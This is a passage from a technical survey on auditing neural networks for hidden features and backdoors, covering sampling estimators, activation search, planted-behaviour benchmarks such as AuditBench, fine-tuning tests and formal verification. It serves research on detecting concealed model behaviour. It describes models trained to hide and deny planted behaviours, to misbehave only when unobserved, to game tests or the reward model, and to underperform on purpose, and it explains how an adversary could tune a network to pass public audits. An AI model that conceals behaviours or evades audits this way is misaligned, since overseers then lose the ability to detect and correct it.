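Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which has since turned to estimating a network's behaviour without running it on samples. Its guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. As Hilton puts it, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" algorithm should be able to estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm derives its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

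Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that this is possible for one simple class of networks. (Wu and Hilton refers to Gabriel Wu.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a particular network's average output over inputs that are independent Gaussian numbers.

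Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of the activations from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian, for which they are all 0. The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are means of 0, variances of 1 and 0 for everything else.
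2. At each multiplication by weights, update the cumulants with an exact formula.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, and use the series to calculate the new cumulants up to a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

For example, if a unit's pre-activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its average activation after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this immediately, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the pre-activations are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the estimate needs corrections from the higher cumulants.

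For networks with n units per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. This rate depends on special treatment of cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, because these stay large however wide the network is. When Wu and colleagues removed that treatment, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

The researchers prove that reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less than the n²/ε² needed for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's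 *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware.

The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. If that probability is below 1/N, estimating it from N samples is less accurate than guessing 0. With about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples, the method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

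The accuracy figures are averages over randomly drawn networks, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on a network that somebody has chosen. Wu and colleagues list adversarially chosen networks as an open problem and expect a solution to require access to the process that selected the weights. The adversary may not give an auditor an honest record of that process.

### From random networks to trained ones

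The method works on random networks because their activations are close to Gaussian and the lowest-order departures from Gaussian matter most. Training can make specific higher-order departures important, and an estimate that omits them can be very inaccurate. For example, an estimate that keeps only the first two orders for the firing unit gives the Gaussian figure that was 170 times too high. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator for trained networks would need "advice" about which departures to track, updated at every training step. How to produce this advice is still a research question.

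The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, suggests how hard this could be. One family of these networks reads a sequence of numbers and finds the position of the second largest. For a 10-parameter network that reads two numbers, the researchers analysed each region of inputs on which the network is linear and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. For a 32-parameter network, they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

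The researchers did not manage this for a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, which has too many linear regions to check one by one. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units approximately compute, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one position left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximations become less accurate for more complex units. The researchers have no estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and say they would consider one a major breakthrough. The network's errors are not rare, since they occur in nearly 5% of cases, and any auditor could measure their rate with a few thousand samples.

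### Rare outputs from a single prompt

So far the randomness has come from the inputs, but a language model in ordinary use also picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. Even a single prompt can therefore lead to very rare outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts importance sampling from statistical physics to this case. The researchers tested how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, continues a fixed prompt with text that is very hard to read. They measured reading difficulty with a standard readability index, φ.

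Instead of sampling continuations with the model's own probabilities p(x), they sampled from

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λφ(x))

where a negative λ favours text that is hard to read and a positive λ favours easy text. To do so, they repeatedly cut the current text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result. They increased the strength of λ in ten stages and combined all the samples into one estimate of the original distribution.

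With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the biased sampling measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. The figures in the tails are rough, since doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by almost their full value, but Dorman and colleagues think their order of magnitude is likely right. Many of the least readable outputs in the samples repeat a syllable dozens of times, and the model gives a high probability to continuing the repetition once it has started.

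The approach can work with black-box access because it needs only the model's continuations, but it also needs a quantity that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues note that if the property of interest is 0 for almost every output, the auditor has to construct a smooth substitute that correlates with it. For the firing unit, the pre-activation is such a substitute, but an auditor without access to the internals could not measure it.

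### Forecasting from the largest observed probabilities

A prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses it in every test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. An auditor can measure it for a few hundred prompts and forecast the largest value among many thousands.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n, under fairly general conditions,

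−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

for some constants C and k. Jones and colleagues fit these to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose, for example, that Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

They tested this on Claude models with automatically written prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In the main test, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

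Jones and colleagues extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude and assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They did not study adversaries who adapt their prompts to the model. A planted trigger would be a problem even if the distribution stayed the same, because the forecast assumes that the worst prompts continue the trend of the ten worst seen so far. In a million random tests of the firing unit, the ten highest values would almost always all be 0, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

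## Searching for an input that activates the feature

An adversary who can choose the input doesn't need the feature to fire often on random inputs. The auditor can also search for a single input that activates it, by treating the feature's value as a score and repeatedly changing the input to raise that score. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace this method, called activation maximisation, to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. Importance sampling also favours inputs likely to activate the feature, but it has to correct its estimate for that bias, whereas a search only has to find one such input.

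Write f(x) for the feature's value on input x. The search looks for

x* = argmax f(x), over all allowed inputs x.

If the search finds an input x for which f(x) is above the threshold, x disproves the absence claim. If it doesn't, the auditor knows only that the maximum of f is at least as high as the best value found. This is only a lower bound, and the absence claim needs a proven upper bound.

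### Climbing on images and on text

Images are the easy case because pixel values can change by small amounts. The search starts from random noise, calculates the gradient of f with respect to every pixel, and moves the image a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η∇f(x)

where η is the step size. It repeats this until the value stops rising. The feature can be a single unit or any direction in a layer.

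Researchers mostly use this search to see what a unit responds to, so they constrain it to produce images that people can recognise. An auditor can drop those constraints if the absence claim covers every possible image. If the claim covers only natural photographs, a patch of noise that activates the feature does not disprove it. The images the search produces, called feature visualisations, can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to the network can make them show patterns unrelated to the unit's behaviour on natural images.

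Text is harder, as *ContextBench* (2025) notes, because it consists of discrete tokens and there is no small step from one word to another. Searching among the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the network and then rounding to the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. The usual solution is a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which works on the tokens themselves:

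1. Calculate the gradient of f with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a rough estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much swapping it in would change f.
2. At each position, keep the few hundred tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to one of those tokens.
4. Run the network on the new prompts, keep the best and repeat.

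The method uses the gradient only to choose candidates, and step 4 measures their true value. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended the method to keep eight prompts at once, each with a different penalty for text to which the language model assigns low probability. Each round generates 32 new prompts from each of the eight, so a run of 300 rounds evaluates 76,800 prompts.

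Such a search can find triggers that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. For example, one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Searching showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone.

### The quantity to climb

The firing unit outputs 1 on the string s and 0 on every other string, so its activation after ReLU doesn't indicate how close a guess is to s. Allowing digits to take values between 0 and 1 hardly helps, because the unit then fires only if the differences between the digits of x and s add up to less than 1. That region makes up 1/30! of the input space, or about 4 × 10⁻³³, and the gradient is 0 everywhere else. A gradient search that starts at a random point therefore almost always stalls. Guessing whole strings without repeats takes 537 million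 attempts on average.

The pre-activation, by contrast, has a gradient of +1 at every position where s has a one and −1 at every position where s has a zero, so a single gradient calculation reveals s. Even without gradients, the auditor can start from any string, flip each digit in turn and keep the flips that raise the value, which takes 31 evaluations. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that ReLU discards the information in negative values. Here, having that information reduces the search from half a billion guesses to 31.

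On the silent unit, the same climb also ends at s, where the pre-activation is 0 and the unit stays silent. This failed search shows that no input activates the unit, but only because the auditor knows that the pre-activation is a weighted sum. Each digit contributes separately, so setting every digit to its better value must give the maximum. In a deep network, the auditor has no guarantee that the climb reaches the maximum.

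Searching on the pre-activation doesn't always work either. Suppose an adversary feeds the firing unit's activation a into a second unit that computes ReLU(a − 0.5), and the absence claim concerns the second unit. Its pre-activation is −0.5 on every string except s, so it is as flat as the first unit's output. The auditor has to go back another layer to find a slope to follow, and if the adversary has hidden the trigger behind a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, there may be no useful slope at any layer.

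Some recent methods climb the alignment between the activations and the feature's direction. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to do the searching. It receives a direction v from inside another model, writes a text x, and earns a reward of

s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

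where hₜ(x) is the vector of activations at token t and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the activation is ReLU(|v| · |hₜ(x)| · cos(v, hₜ(x)) + b), so the reward can improve while the feature itself is still at 0. Once trained, the generator is also cheap to run. The researchers' implementation of GCG took 82 times as much computing time as having the generator write 64 texts.

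### How far searches fall short

Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "for example" neuron, changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, so an auditor who had made only the worst run would have missed what the neuron mainly detects and might have certified that it never exceeds 5. Even 10.2 is only a lower bound on the neuron's maximum activation, because another run could find a higher value.

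Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why such searches get stuck. They searched for inputs to 486 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and compared the results with the highest activations known from a large body of text. On a harder subset of 50 features, repeated runs of GCG from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of that known maximum. Starting from model-written text instead of random tokens gave a better result in 62% of comparisons. The gradient was also a poor predictor of which token swaps would help. The swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the tokens GCG had shortlisted, although the largest gains tended to come from tokens the gradient ranked highly.

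Some searches ended at a lower activation than ordinary text was already known to produce, so they clearly missed the maximum. Comparing two search methods reveals more misses. ADAPT, the researchers' own method, starts from many short prompts in parallel and combines gradient-based swaps with tokens that are likely under the language model. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features and a lower one on 29.6%, so on practically every feature at least one of the two methods stopped short of the maximum.

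The trained generator has a better record, but it misses some kinds of features more than others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 512 features that it had not seen in training. It activated 89% of them within eight attempts, but failed to activate 6.5% in 64 attempts. It was more likely to miss rare features and features that depend on a token's position or on layout. It failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features related to a topic. Inputs that activate the missed features did exist, since a language model that had seen examples from ordinary text could write new ones.

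These figures also show that repeating the search can add little. Eight attempts missed 11% of features, and 64 attempts still missed 6.5%. If every feature had the same chance of firing on each attempt, 64 attempts would have missed only about 0.11⁸, or two in a hundred million. Most of the features that the first eight attempts missed were hard for this generator to activate, and further attempts of the same kind were unlikely to succeed.

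### What a failed search is worth

How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how often that search succeeds when there is something to find. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the feature is present, and let r be the search's recall, the share of features truly present that it finds. If every reported find comes with a witness that the auditor has checked, the search never "finds" an absent feature, and Bayes' rule gives

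P(absent | not found) = (1 − π) / ((1 − π) + π(1 − r)).

If π = 0.2 and r = 0.6, then out of 1,000 such networks, 800 lack the feature and 200 have it. The search finds the feature in 120 of the 200 and misses it in 80. It therefore finds nothing in 880 networks, and 800 of those, or 91%, lack the feature. The failed search raises the auditor's confidence that the feature is absent from 80% to 91%.

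Reaching 99% from the same prior would require a recall of 0.96. With a recall of 0, the auditor stays at 80% however long the search ran, so the number of prompts or GPU hours is a poor measure of an audit. The prior matters just as much. With π = 0.5, a recall of 0.6 gives only 71%.

On the twins, testing a million random strings has a recall of only about 0.001, which is why finding no activation barely changed the probability of absence for the auditor who started at 50%. Climbing the pre-activation has a recall of 1 on this pair, so if it finds no activation, that probability rises from 50% to 100%.

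### Measuring recall with planted features

Nobody knows r in advance for a real network. Researchers estimate it by planting features in test networks, giving the networks to an auditor who doesn't know what was planted, and counting how many of the planted features the auditor finds.

An early benchmark of this kind, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planted 12 trojans (backdoors) of three types in image classifiers. It tested whether 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the output, could pick out the trigger. It also tested seven synthesis tools, which construct images from scratch by activation maximisation or similar methods. The synthesis tools did better despite having less information, but according to the paper they still left much room for improvement, and it introduced two new ones. Twelve trojans are also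 too few to establish a high recall, because even a tool that found all 12 could have a true recall as low as 78% (at 95% confidence, treating the trojans as independent).

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did the same for language models on a larger scale. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests only because the answers are built in. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones. The other was fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour.

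Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The weaker method showed the model examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. There were 13 set-ups, with 16 runs for each set-up and model. The table gives some of the success rates. Its last column gives the probability of absence, calculated from the formula using the success rate as the recall and 0.2 as π.

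| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate | P(absent given not found) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text continuation, many generated prompts | 58.0% | 90% |
| Writing the user's turn, many generated prompts | 53.2% | 90% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, many generated prompts | 51.6% | 89% |
| None | 35.5% | 86% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% | 85% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | 84% |

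The three best tools have a second language model write a varied set of prompts and run them all on the target. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the auditor rarely used them. The auditor never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that read or alter the target's activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but failed to interpret it. In the model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features about the format of programming problems, and the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles.

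How the behaviour got into the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. For the latter group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

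Recall varies too much between behaviours for a single average to be a good value for r. With chat alone, the auditor identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. If π = 0.2, the probability that the behaviour is absent after a failed search is 98% for the first and 84% for the second. To certify that a model has no secret loyalty, an auditor needs the recall for secret loyalties, and 14 behaviours are a small sample for estimating the recall for any other behaviour.

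The success rates also differ from recall in the sense of the formula. The auditor in these experiments always had to name ten behaviours, so it could never report that it had found nothing. It would have named ten for a model with nothing planted in it, and someone would then have to check each one. If a search wrongly reports a find in a fraction q of the networks that lack the feature, the formula becomes

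P(absent | not found) = (1 − π)(1 − q) / ((1 − π)(1 − q) + π(1 − r)).

A 10% false-alarm rate lowers the earlier 91% only to 90%. The bigger problem is that the auditor would also refuse to certify 80 of the 800 clean networks.

Human auditors have done well in at least one such test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a language model without knowing what its developers had planted, and three of them discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three successes out of four are compatible with a recall as low as about 25%, at 95% confidence. All four teams examined the same model, so the result is better evidence about the teams than about how easy other objectives would be to find. Each team can also take the test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In another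 auditing game, access to prompts and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

### Fine-tuning as a search

A witness can also be a fine-tuning run. But enough training will teach almost any behaviour to almost any model, so success alone proves little. For example, reducing b, the constant the silent unit subtracts, from |s| to |s| − 1 makes the unit fire on s, but doesn't show that it fired on s before the change. The amount of change required distinguishes the twins, since the firing unit needs none.

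Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this difference into a test. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them for about 100 steps, updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. If e(p) is a score for how strongly the model then shows the behaviour, the test statistic is

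R = e(p) / e(1),

the share of the effect of full fine-tuning that limited fine-tuning achieves. The auditor compares R with its value for a model believed not to have the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model. If p is too small, neither model learns anything. If it is too large, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

In the first experiment, five models misbehaved only when their instructions said nobody would review the answers. One, for instance, left out obvious safety warnings. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from five well-behaved counterparts, but fine-tuning 5% of the parameters separated all five pairs. The test's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the triggering instruction.

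It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

None of this yet gives an auditor a value for r. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. They also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their shared starting model, but they had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly. In the first experiment, one of the five behaviours, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard to bring out even in the model that had it. The test also needs examples of the behaviour, so the auditor must already suspect the right one,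 and a positive result does not show which input triggers it.

### Features that somebody meant to hide

Recall measured on planted features probably overstates recall against a determined adversary, partly because of how researchers plant the features. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning alters a small and interpretable part of a network's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than a model whose behaviour emerged more diffusely from training. Their results also suggest that concealment can matter a lot, even though they trained the models only to withhold confessions, not to defeat particular tools.

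An adversary can also choose a kind of trigger that the tools are bad at finding. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested their generator on 48 small backdoors, each of which reads one direction in the network and writes to another. The trigger was a word such as "Norway" or "violin" in 32 of them and a three-digit code in the other 16. When the researchers supplied the direction that the backdoor reads, 69% of the texts generated for the word backdoors named the word. None of the texts for the code backdoors named the code, although those backdoors fired on 95% of prompts that contained it. An auditor who knew the form of the trigger could try all 1,000 codes, but an adversary can avoid this by using a longer code, as the twins do with 30 binary digits. When the researchers instead supplied the direction that a code backdoor writes to, 21% of the texts named what the code would release, so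 an auditor might learn that something was hidden without learning how to trigger it.

The most serious problem is that the adversary can run the audit first. Suppose the auditor's tools are public and have a recall of 0.6 on planted features. An adversary trains ten versions of a network, each hiding the feature in a different way, tests them all and submits one that passes. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. If the real audit repeats the same tests, its recall on the submitted network is 0, and the formula gives the auditor's starting 80% instead of 91%. The auditor can keep some tools private so that the adversary cannot test against them, but a feature that escapes the public tools may well escape similar private ones.

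## Proving that no input activates the feature

A failed search leaves open whether a better one would have succeeded. A proof settles the matter by bounding the feature from above on every allowed input at once. Let h(x) be the vector of activations at some layer, w the feature's direction, τ the threshold and X the set of allowed inputs. The auditor has to show that

max w·h(x) ≤ τ, over all x in X.

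A search raises the lower bound on the feature's maximum activation over X. Verification uses the network's weights to lower the upper bound, so it needs white-box access. Once the upper bound falls to τ, no input in X can activate the feature, whatever the adversary knows.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range. For the twins, each digit lies between 0 and 1. A digit with weight +1 adds between 0 and 1 to the pre-activation, and a digit with weight −1 adds between −1 and 0. Adding the highest values and subtracting b gives an upper bound of |s| − b, which is 1 for the firing unit and 0 for the silent one. Thirty additions therefore prove that the silent unit never fires, while a million random tests almost never distinguish it from the firing unit.

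An interval bound can be higher than the true maximum, so the bound of 1 doesn't by itself show that the firing unit can fire. Here the bound is exact because each digit enters the sum only once, and the digits that produce it are those of the witness s.

In a deeper network, each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges. This is called bound propagation, and it takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

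### Tightening the bounds

Intervals lose track of how numbers depend on each other. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes

y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z)

with two identical units whose outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The true value of y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range from 0 to 1 and allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0, so it concludes only that y ≤ 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such overestimates can lead to "stupid mistakes", although it considers the general approach effective in practice.

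Linear relaxation keeps the connection to z by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1,

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

for any slope a between 0 and 1. To bound y from above, the verifier uses the upper line for the unit with the positive weight and the lower line for the unit with the negative weight:

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − az = 1/2 + (1/2 − a)z.

With a = 0 or a = 1, this bound can still be as high as 1. With a = 1/2, z cancels and y ≤ 0.5. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only loosens it. Modern verifiers adjust the slopes of many units together using gradients.

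To lower the upper bound on y from 0.5 to 0, the verifier splits the problem on the sign of z. If z ≤ 0, both units output 0, so y = 0. If z ≥ 0, both output z, so y = z − z = 0. In the second case, the verifier must still track that both outputs equal z. With intervals alone, it would again subtract one range of [0, 1] from another and get an upper bound of 1.

Branch-and-bound calculates an upper bound on the feature's activation. If the bound is above τ, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and repeats the process on each case. It stops when the bound for every case is below τ or when it finds an input that activates the feature above τ.

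Each split can double the number of cases. Suppose a network adds 30 of these cancelling pairs, each with its own input z. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 15 on the sum, and each split lowers that bound by 0.5. Proving that the sum is at most 1 therefore takes 28 splits in every branch, or 2²⁸ cases, about 268 million. Someone who noticed that the pairs don't interact could check them separately, in 60 cases.

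Exact encodings hand the problem to a general-purpose solver instead. In mixed-integer programming, each ReLU gets an extra variable d that must be 0 or 1. For an input z between −1 and 1 and an output r, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ d and r ≤ z + 1 − d.

To test a claim that no input activates the feature, mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU, r = max(0, z), with linear constraints and a binary variable d. If d = 0, the constraints force r = 0 and z ≤ 0. If d = 1, they force r = z and z ≥ 0. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat each ReLU as a logical choice between the same two cases, and use each contradiction they reach to rule out other combinations. Given enough time, both approaches can settle any claim of this kind about a ReLU network, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time may grow exponentially with the network's size.

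### The scale of current proofs

An annual competition tests verification tools on a set of benchmarks. For each task, a tool has a limited time to either prove a property or produce an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. The year before, eight teams competed on 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

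| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Region covered | Tasks settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Test networks with a special lattice structure | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
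| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one image, from one pixel to all | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be. Tools handled networks with tens of millions of parameters when the input had two dimensions or stayed close to a single image. The CIFAR-100 figure is lower than it would be on ordinary images because the benchmark's designers removed the tasks that a basic method could prove.

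Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One such classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, correctly classified 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stayed correctly classified under small changes. Across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks unresolved after 1,000 seconds on each.

An adversary can do the opposite and make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. If a unit's input z is always positive, its output is simply z and needs no splitting. But for any constant c,

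z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c,

and a verifier may have to split both of the new units. The competition included a benchmark built with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites networks to have this effect. The two leading tools settled all 120 of its tasks, while a deliberately simple baseline settled 43%. An auditor who refuses to certify when time runs out gives up completeness but stays sound.

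Bugs in the verifier are a bigger threat to soundness. The competition's organisers recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The counts ranged from one, for α,β-CROWN and another tool, to 955, for an entry with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although an AI coding assistant wrote it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

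Rounding can also invalidate a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. For example, a silent unit whose pattern s has three ones, with weights of ±0.1 and b = 0.3, has a highest pre-activation of exactly 0 in exact arithmetic. In standard double precision, however, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the unit fires on s. The auditor can avoid this by proving that the pre-activation stays below the threshold by more than the possible rounding error, or by using a tool that accounts for rounding.

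### Small neighbourhoods and whole input spaces

Most of the competition's image tasks cover only images close to a known one. A typical task lets every colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph rise or fall by one step on a scale of 0 to 255. That allows about 3³⁰⁷² images, or about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images of that size. Adding a secret sticker that turns a few dozen pixels bright yellow would usually produce an image far outside this set.

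Such proofs may reveal little about a planted trigger, as with the twins. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 random strings and proves, for each, that no string within three digit changes activates the unit. Each neighbourhood contains 4,526 strings, so together they cover at most 0.42% of all strings. The firing unit would pass this audit more than 99% of the time, with all 1,000 proofs valid.

Proofs over a whole input space are so far practical mainly for networks with a handful of inputs, such as controllers that read a few positions and speeds. An auditor can extend them to image networks by adding a generator, a second network that produces images from a few numbers, and verifying the two networks together. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws the road ahead from five numbers and another network estimates the distance to a vehicle. The best tools settled 20 of 21 tasks,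 although each task covered only small ranges of the five numbers. An auditor could use a generator to cover every position and colour of a suspected sticker, but the proof would not cover triggers that the generator cannot draw.

### Transformers

Language models are harder to verify because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the field as still at a very early stage. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two linear bounds on their product are

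qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3, and the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first gives −1 and the second gives 3. Taking the lower of the two bounds at each point would be best, but the result is no longer linear and takes a lot of computation to propagate. Since the smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), the researchers rewrite the combined bound with a ReLU and then apply the relaxations already developed for ReLUs. They tested this on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of sentences, including the small language model TinyBERT. It gave tighter results than the previous best method in most of the 1,400 tasks, all of which concerned small changes to known sentences.

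Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify something closer to an internal feature, namely which earlier word an attention head attends to most. They tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words, using 60 sentences with a repeated name. When every number representing the input could change by up to 0.0005, they could prove that the most-attended word stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but could prove it in only one sentence for the other. At 0.002, they could not prove it for either head in any sentence.

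The researchers' calibration puts changes of 0.001 to 0.002 at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest alternative token. The certified neighbourhoods therefore appear to contain no sentence except the original, so they are far too small to rule out a trigger phrase. The certificates for deeper layers also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a bound based on samples is not a proof, and an adversary might be able to choose weights for which the bound is too low.

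### Properties of concepts inside the network

Verifiers usually check a network's final output, but they can check an internal feature in the same way. The auditor cuts the network off at the chosen layer and adds one output that computes w·h(x). Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use this idea to state rules about concepts, attaching a linear probe to a layer for each concept. A concept counts as present when w·h(x) + c exceeds a threshold, so it occupies a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary in activation space.

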